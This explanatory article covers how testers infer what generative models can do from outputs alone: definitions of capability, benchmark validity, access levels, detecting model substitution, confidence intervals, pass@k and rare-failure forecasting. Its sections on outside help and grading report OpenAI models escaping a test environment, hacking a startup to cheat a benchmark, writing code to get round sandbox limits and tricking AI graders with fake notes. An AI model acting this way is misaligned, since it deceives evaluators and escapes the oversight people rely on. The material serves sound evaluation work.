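# Inferring what a generative model can do from its outputs alone

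## What a capability claim says and what an outside tester can see

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Its developer trains it with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's output resembles the examples in a huge collection of data. Engineers do not program the resulting abilities individually, so even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. A court, a regulator or an independent safety tester usually cannot see the weights or the training data, and has to reason from the model's outputs alone. Copyright suits and decisions about whether a new model is safe to release now depend on this kind of reasoning.

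### From a prompt to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary customer-service program with only four possible next tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for each: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax formula raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A separate routine, the decoder, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. One early draw can completely change the rest of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations twenty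 tokens long.

Whoever runs the model can change the probability of each output without changing the weights, by adjusting the temperature, which divides every score before the softmax step. The program denies the request about 0.08% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 7.9% of the time at 2.0, a hundredfold difference. Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt, but they also produce a new picture from each new random start.

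A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives a very slightly different total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is the most probable. With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

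*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also affect a model's answers. The effect is worst in reasoning models, because they write out long intermediate working in which an early error can spread. An outside tester should therefore treat any single answer as one sample from a range of possible answers, even at settings that look deterministic.

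### Two definitions of capability

If a model gets a sum right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, it is unclear what to report about its ability to add. Philosophers have long had the same problem with people, and one old answer is that a person can do something if they would do it, were they to try. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt that answer to machines. They propose, roughly, that a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries".

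Before counting successes, a tester has to decide what counts as a question and what counts as a right answer. Harding and Sharadin call this choice the operationalisation construct. For two-digit addition, the natural construct takes any pair of two-digit numbers as a query and accepts only their sum. The query is separate from the prompt. A tester can present the pair 23 and 34 as "What is 23 + 34?" or as a story about apples, and that wording is part of the background conditions, along with the temperature and the rest of the set-up.

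An output counts as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. "Trying" in this sense requires no inner will. Harding and Sharadin propose to check for it by altering the input. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rephrasing the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. But 57 could also be correct by coincidence. If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, and so fail the check. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and 57 happened to come up, rewording the question would probably produce a different number.

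Without the extra condition, a model that succeeds reliably under some conditions would count as having the capability even if it relied on shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer, its performance dropped.

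Their testing procedure follows from the definition. The tester generates many queries, runs them under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check for whether the model was trying, and determines whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin concede most of the analysis's weak points. A tester who sees only outputs cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs on every input. For a task like translation, nearly any change to the input changes the right answer, so the tester has no harmless rewording to try. A more awkward case is a hypothetical model trained so well that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. One possible repair is to require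 that the model give some real probability to outputs that would count as an attempt.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability as any function of a model's score distributions over an entire task family, which is the whole set of tasks that a claim is about. Each task supplies questions and a judge that scores the output, and it has a distribution of scores because outputs vary. The definition does not refer to whether the model is trying.

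Two-digit addition is an example of a task family. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so the family has 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums, each a separate task, and the judge records 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If μ(a, b) is the probability that the model gets a + b wrong, one possible capability measure is the average of μ over all 8,100 sums, and another is the largest μ. These measures can differ widely. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of error on every sum, while another always gets 8,019 sums right and the other 81 wrong. Both have an average error of 1%, but the worst-case error is 1% for the first and 100% for the second. The worst case matters to anyone who relies on the second model for one of those 81 sums.

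The two definitions mostly agree about addition. A model that had stored all 8,100 answers would count as capable under either definition, and Harding and Sharadin accept that memorising every case in a range is one way of being able to handle it. A capability claim has to state its range because the same model would have no stored answers for three-digit sums.

The definitions treat refusals differently. Suppose a model declines to answer half the sums. If the judge marks a refusal as an error, Wu and colleagues' average error is at least 50%, whereas Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals as non-attempts and look only at the remaining half. Counting refusals as errors is better for predicting what users will get. Discarding them is better for finding out what the model could do if someone got round the refusals, though the result becomes unreliable when few attempts remain. A workable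 definition that draws on both is that a capability is what a model can do across a stated range of tasks, under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it.

### Whether the test measures the ability

Nobody tests a large task family in full, so testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and make a claim about something wider. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim. A set of sums like 23 + 34, where no digit carries, has poor construct validity as a test of two-digit addition because it omits the 3,645 sums in which the units add up to ten or more.

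Benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. The paper gives the example of questions reused from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Such exams use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how the model handles larger ones. Of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a definition that experts contest. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Scores can also understate ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, so a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses the mark.

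Validity also depends on where people will use the model. Harding and Sharadin's example is a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. If most of the reviews it sorts will be of romantic comedies, the test should contain plenty of those.

### "It can", "it often does" and "it cannot"

"The model produces X" may mean that the model can produce X or that it often does. These two claims need different evidence, and the claim that it cannot produce X needs more evidence than either.

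The claim that a model can do a task requires only that it succeeds under some favourable set of conditions, so the tester may pick the most helpful prompt and the best settings. The tester still needs to see success across a range of queries and to have some check against coincidence. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given long enough, it would print 57 in answer to 23 + 34, along with every other possible text, but it would be silly to credit it with arithmetic. How much reliability to ask for depends on the stakes. A tester would want a good record before calling a model competent at sums, but a single case of hate speech may be enough to cause concern.

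"It often does" is a claim about propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends" to do. To test a propensity claim, an outside tester needs to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, by measuring its rate over prompts and settings like those of real users. A prompt that someone refined for weeks until it worked is good evidence that the system can produce the behaviour, but almost no evidence that it often does.

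Tendencies can also look like missing ability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from the standard model of test performance, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. But a test-taker can have too much of a tendency as well as too little, so the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a hill-shaped curve with an ideal band in the middle.

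One illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is correct. A model that tends to take risks may pick the third and one that tends to avoid them may pick the first, and both would be wrong even if they can do the multiplication. Across six families of language models, ability and tendency together predicted results better than either did alone.

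"It cannot" is the hardest of the three to support. It means that the model would not reliably succeed under any conditions, including prompts and settings that nobody has thought of, however many attempts it gets. A success puts a lower bound on a model's ability by showing that it can do at least that much. Supporting "it cannot" requires an upper bound, and a run of failures provides one only to the extent that the tester searched well. Wu and colleagues prove that for some worst-case claims no feasible number of queries would be enough.

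### The model and the system

People outside the developer do not normally deal with a bare network. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be only the function that turns tokens into scores. The system consists of the model plus the decoder, filters that screen requests and answers, instructions that the developer inserts before the user's first message, and tools such as a search engine. Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary between model and system is largely a convention. They sensibly suggest that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the thing being evaluated.

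The additions can raise or lower a test result. A system with a calculator may get all 8,100 sums right even though the network adds badly on its own, in which case the test has measured the network's skill at calling a calculator. A system with a hidden instruction to discuss only parcel deliveries may answer no sums at all. A perfect filter that blocks every harmful answer of some kind prevents the system from delivering such an answer, but the model can still produce one, so the filter only masks the ability. Philosophers use a similar example of a person holding a vase in thick bubble wrap. The person still has the general ability to break vases but cannot break that one at that moment.

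Whether to test the model or the whole system depends on the question. To learn what customers will encounter in a product, a tester needs the system with its filters on. To learn what happens when a filter fails, or when someone else obtains the weights, the tester needs the model itself. The two are easy to confuse, especially after a failure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the safeguards on a released product can hide the full extent of the model's ability. If the model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the ability, or its hidden instructions may forbid an answer. These cases look the same to a tester who hasn't read the instructions, but one who has may be able to tell which it was.

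The system can also change between tests, so two testers who disagree about the same product may have tested different models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an old product name without announcing it. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system_fingerprint" field to help users track changes.

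### Levels of access

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Ordinary customers have this level of access, and external evaluators often have little more. Charnock and colleagues mainly object that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at finding the right prompts. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour.

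Grey-box access adds partial information or control, and the most useful addition is often the list of token probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a black-box tester would need about 53 tries on average to see the customer-service program deny the request once, and far more to estimate how often it does. A tester who can read the probabilities gets the 1.9% from a single query. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, which is further training on data the tester chooses. Harding and Sharadin argue that if a very small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

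Some developers also give testers a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the tester still reads only outputs. "Grey-box" makes more sense, because the tester gets a control that no customer has, and one of the most common reasons for mistaking a refusal for an inability is removed.

With white-box access, the tester can read and alter the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. The tester can also compute gradients, which show how a small change at one point would shift the result. This can uncover abilities that no prompt had revealed. It also lets the tester investigate more directly what kind of computation produced the 57, a question that Harding and Sharadin's check can address only from outside.

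Developers have reasons to withhold deeper levels of access. Charnock and colleagues report that an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from token probabilities alone, and that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

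## What a single successful output proves

A tester with only black-box access can prove that a system can produce X by recording it doing so once. That success shows that the system's chance of producing X under those conditions was above zero, even if every later attempt fails.

A single successful output proves only that a model can produce that output, and people usually want to know whether it has an ability. Sometimes the output is all that matters. If a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of fraud, it can make false accusations, and the victim will not care whether it did so by chance. One correct sum is much weaker evidence that a model can add, because the answer may be a coincidence. Before crediting a system with an ability, a tester has to rule out other ways it could have got the answer.

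### Answers from the prompt or a leaked test

Sometimes the prompt contains the answer. A user who asks "Did the war end in 1648?" and is told yes has learned almost nothing about the model's knowledge of history. Longer prompts are harder to judge because they may include pasted documents, worked examples or hints that the tester added after earlier attempts failed. To get a baseline, the tester gives the same prompt to a much weaker model, or to a person who knows nothing about the subject, and sees whether they also get the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

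The model may also have seen the answer in its training data. Developers collect much of that data from the internet, where people post test questions with their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions have leaked, and a model gets all 30 right but only 40% of the other 70. It scores 58%, although it would score about 40% on questions it had never seen.

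The most reliable control is to write new questions after the developer finishes training the model, and to keep them private. They have to be as hard as the old ones, or a lower score might only mean the new test is harder. An easier control is to alter an old question, as in Harding and Sharadin's check. If the model still gives the old answer after the numbers in the question change, it had probably memorized that answer.

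### Help from a tool or a person

A model with internet access may find an answer instead of working it out. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked a startup to cheat on a benchmark. A high score obtained this way would be poor evidence that the models could solve the benchmark's problems.

Testers can cut off the model's internet access, but they need to check that the cut-off works. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an internal OpenAI model tried to get online from a restricted environment after its approved connection failed. If customers will have the same search engine, testers can leave it on and credit any success to the whole system. Testers can also log everything the model does and every message it receives.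 A full log shows human help, such as a tester pointing out a mistake or choosing which of several plans to pursue.

An outsider may not know whether a product looks things up. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) infer such hidden properties by comparing a system's answers with those of systems whose properties the tester knows. One of their tasks was to find systems with access to restricted documents.

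The choice of questions matters a great deal. Helm and colleagues trained 100 versions of a small model, half of them on data that included politics, and tried to tell the two groups apart. Questions about politics worked much better than questions on topics that none of the versions had trained on. In the simplest case, if a share ρ of the available questions is uninformative about the property, the probability that m randomly chosen questions are all uninformative is ρ^m. With ρ = 0.9 and fifty questions, that probability is about 0.5%, though the method also needs enough known systems for comparison.

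### Successes picked from many attempts

A program that guesses at random on a ten-question quiz with four options per question will get seven or more right about once in 285 runs. Someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one such score, and could publish that run as proof that the program knows the subject. To prevent this, testers should log every attempt and decide in advance which ones count.

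Selection is less misleading when luck cannot explain a success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrowly defined hacking challenges at least once. Random typing does not solve challenges like these, so this is good evidence that the model can solve those 20. It is weak evidence that the model usually solves them, and a count of challenges solved "at least once" can only rise with more attempts. For a different set of tests, Irregular instead gives an average success rate of 59%.

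When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An account of one successful run would have been true, but it would not have shown whether the model succeeded 3 times out of 10 or every time, because estimating a success rate takes repeated sampling.

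### Grading errors

A grader's mistakes matter most when correct outputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the grader passes all 10 but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. It will pass about 50 wrong outputs along with the 10 correct ones, so any single pass is probably a mistake.

Testers often use a second AI model as the grader, and the model under test may try to influence the grader. Kovacs reports that an OpenAI model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes. This single case doesn't show how often such tricks succeed.

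In blind grading, the grader does not know which system produced an answer or what result the tester hopes for. The tester can also show the grader only the finished answer, without the model's notes. Mixing in answers that the tester knows are wrong shows how often the grader passes them. Choosing a task whose result a simple program can check, such as finding a secret number, is better still.

### Which model answered

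A successful output also has to come from the model being tested. Many companies sell access to models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive text. A provider can save money by running a compressed version of the advertised model, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model without telling the customer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: whether two collections of text come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers position by position. If k is the number of positions at which two answers match, the distance between the trusted copy P and the API's model Q is:

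average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

Suppose every answer is one word. The trusted copy returns "Queens" 90% of the time and "Brooklyn" 10% of the time, while the API returns each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two answers from the API match with probability 0.5, as do one answer from the trusted copy and one from the API. The distance is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

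Two samples from the same model differ a little by chance. The tester therefore measures the distance between many pairs of samples from the trusted copy, and flags the API only if its distance from the trusted copy is larger than 95% of those distances. The tester can also use an earlier sample from the same API as the trusted sample, to check whether a model with secret weights has changed.

The power of such a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed versions of five models and versions with a hidden statistical watermark. Power was much lower against the mildest compression, which stores each weight as a 16-bit number. The test detected swaps between entirely different models with 100% power, except within Meta's Llama family, where it missed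 a swap between the models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights about a quarter of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine providers and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The test detects a difference but not its cause, so this result does not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

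Honest providers also change the temperature, penalise repeated words or add hidden instructions, often without documenting it. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) examines how well tests work when they must avoid false alarms across all these settings. With 200 requests for short answers, adapted versions of two tests, Gao and colleagues' and a rival, had zero power to detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. The rival, which *DiFR* (2025) credits to Zhu and colleagues, ranks each API answer against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. In a separate check on one model, Gao and colleagues' test still had zero power with ten answers per prompt and 25% of requests diverted.

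TokenRhythm's method looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. For each answer, the method adds up how far the tokens' surprisal exceeds the average under the model's probabilities, then divides the total by the standard deviation to get a score, z.

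A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature at which the z scores add up to roughly zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than a legitimate change would normally produce.

*API-TAIL* never had a false-alarm rate above 6.9% on 26 honest services. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. But it had zero power, even with 400 requests, against one older Qwen model running on the developer's own platform with default settings. When another provider supplied the same older model, power was 69% with 200 requests. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check closed models such as GPT and Claude.

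*AgentProv* (2026) argues that tests on text can falsely accuse an honest provider of substituting one model for another, and instead compares which tools a model calls in set situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. These were all real substitutions, so the result doesn't show how often the method would accuse an honest provider.

All these tests compare batches of answers, and none can identify the model behind a single answer. If a provider sends 10% of its requests to another model, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the other model produced a tester's one striking success, or more if that model is better at the task. The tester can repeat the task and record any version identifier the provider supplies. Getting the model directly from its developer is safer, though the tester still has to trust the developer about which version it is.

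### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

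According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, after an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9 and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describe the main conditions:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.
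- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It lacked recent software updates, and the institute had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation.
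- The models had no internet access. Their instructions contained only the goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section by recovering one stored credential.

These conditions rule out most of the other explanations. The prompt gave no solution, the network was new, and the model could not get help from a person or the internet. Luck is not a serious possibility either, because a blind guess at the 128-bit credential has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being right. The credential is also easy to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the setup error alone did not make the task easy. They do not prove that the older model cannot do the task, and the institute notes that more time or different prompting might have been enough for it to succeed.

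The 23 successes prove that both Astra models, with safeguards off and standard security software, can take control of this network from this starting position without human help. One logged success from each model would have proved that. The 23 together also show that the models do it reliably under those conditions. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on it.

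The result does not show that either model could break in from outside, avoid an alert security team or repeat the result through the public product. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI tightened the safeguards before launch. Some coverage made the typical run sound quicker than it was. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

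The institute says that its results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest risk level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The models devised new ways to attack a hardened network, but it is less certain that they did so end to end, because the setup error let them skip the initial break-in. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with an existing foothold.

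## Estimating how often a model produces something

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, an observed success rate of 30%. The true rate, the share of successes in an endless series of such attempts, could be very different. A tester can estimate the likely difference if the attempts are independent and resemble the situation the tester cares about.

### Confidence intervals and related questions

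The standard error measures how much an observed rate tends to vary from one experiment to the next. For a rate p observed in n attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 3 successes in 10 attempts, that is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14.5 percentage points. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of 30% gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 58%. Intervals made this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. The formula is rough with so few attempts, and an exact calculation gives 7% to 65%. If the model had succeeded 300 times in 1,000, the interval would be 27% to 33%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many attempts.

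The formula doesn't work when results are related. Suppose a reading test has 100 questions, ten on each of ten passages, and a model answers every question correctly on seven passages and incorrectly on the other three. It scores 70%, and the formula gives an interval of 61% to 79%. But the ten results for each passage are identical, so nine of them add no information. The test effectively contains ten observations, and the same formula with n = 10 gives 42% to 98%.

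Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, then:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum includes every pair of different questions in the same group, in both orders. Most of these products are positive when a model does well or badly on whole passages, which increases the error, but they roughly cancel out when scores within a passage are unrelated.

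Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, widening the 95% interval from ±1.7 to ±3.2 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so Miller averages the answers to each question and computes the standard error from those averages. A tester who asks 100 questions ten times each would therefore use 100 averages, not 1,000 separate answers. Repetition reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) that comes from randomness in the answers, but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions,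 two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more can cut it by at most two thirds. If the answer is a single token, a tester who can read token probabilities reaches that limit with one query per question.

Setting the temperature to zero can remove the randomness with less computation, but Miller advises against it because it can change the quantity being measured. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1, its average score at the normal temperature is 67%. At zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, and the score becomes 75%.

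None of these methods is new, but few evaluators use them. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that applies them to benchmark results, and notes that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

### How retries make a rare success likely

Someone who can retry cares about the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is 0.99^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. It exceeds 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459.

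A tester doesn't know the true rate, and putting the observed rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a different estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-attempt selections that contain only failures. *CodeGen* (2022), which introduced a family of coding models, uses 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100.

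Suppose 2 of the 200 attempts succeed. For k = 10 the fraction simplifies to (190 × 189)/(200 × 199) = 0.902, so pass@10 is about 9.8%. For k = 100 it is (100 × 99)/(200 × 199) = 0.249, so pass@100 is about 75%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single estimate can be far off. Two successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 0.12% to 3.6%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere from 11% to 97%.

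A 1% success rate averaged over many tasks may not grow like this with repeated attempts. If a model solves the same one task in a hundred on every attempt and never solves the others, retrying adds nothing. The person retrying also has to recognise a success, which is easy when a program must pass a test and much harder when a novice asks for laboratory instructions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much retries can matter for safety. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small models without any tricks to get round refusals. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

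Another AI model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors, so the 74% is less certain than the number of samples suggests.

### What zero failures show

If a behaviour never appears in a test, the observed rate is zero and the standard error formula gives zero too, as if the tester were certain. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced no events. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

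(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Zero events in 1,000 trials therefore puts the upper bound at about 0.3%. For a service that handles a million queries a day, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 events a day. To lower the bound to one event a day, the tester would need three million trials without an event.

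The same reasoning applies when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs. The approximation is crude for so few trials, but the exact calculation, 0.05^(1/12), gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% on the success rate. The model may therefore still fail in about one run in five under those conditions.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it is not evidence against a hidden trigger that none of those prompts contained.

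Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes even more trials than bounding its rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. They found a method that needs fewer runs because failures cluster in certain versions of a problem. They made about 100,000 versions of each school maths problem by varying the names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

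The method learns which values tend to cause failures, tests those values more often, and then adjusts the failure count to correct for the extra testing. Suppose such a value appears in 1% of all versions but in half of those tested. Each failure on it then counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. It also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one problem, two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

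The method needs only outputs, but the tester must be able to list the possible inputs and must see some failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of questions. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

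Their estimates also show that the rate for one prompt may reveal little about the rate for a slightly different one. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" For the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the estimate was 28%.

### Forecasting outputs too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size is unlikely to contain one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures by measuring how close test queries come to causing them. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour in question. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always get a harmless answer, but it is much closer to failure than a query with a probability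 of 1 in 10 billion.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, implies that for many distributions the highest scores on this plot fall close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they read off the line's score for one query in 100,000.

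Suppose, as an invented example, that −log p is 16 for the query that ranks at 1 in 100 and 8 for the query that ranks at 1 in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 9 million and 1 in 3,000. On a straight line, −log p halves with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4 at 1 in 10,000 and 2 at 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 14% of the time (e^−2), although a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown nothing.

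Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The main method's errors still averaged 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

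Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which a tester can calculate from token probabilities. A black-box tester has to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling. A smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with 100 or 500 answers per query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

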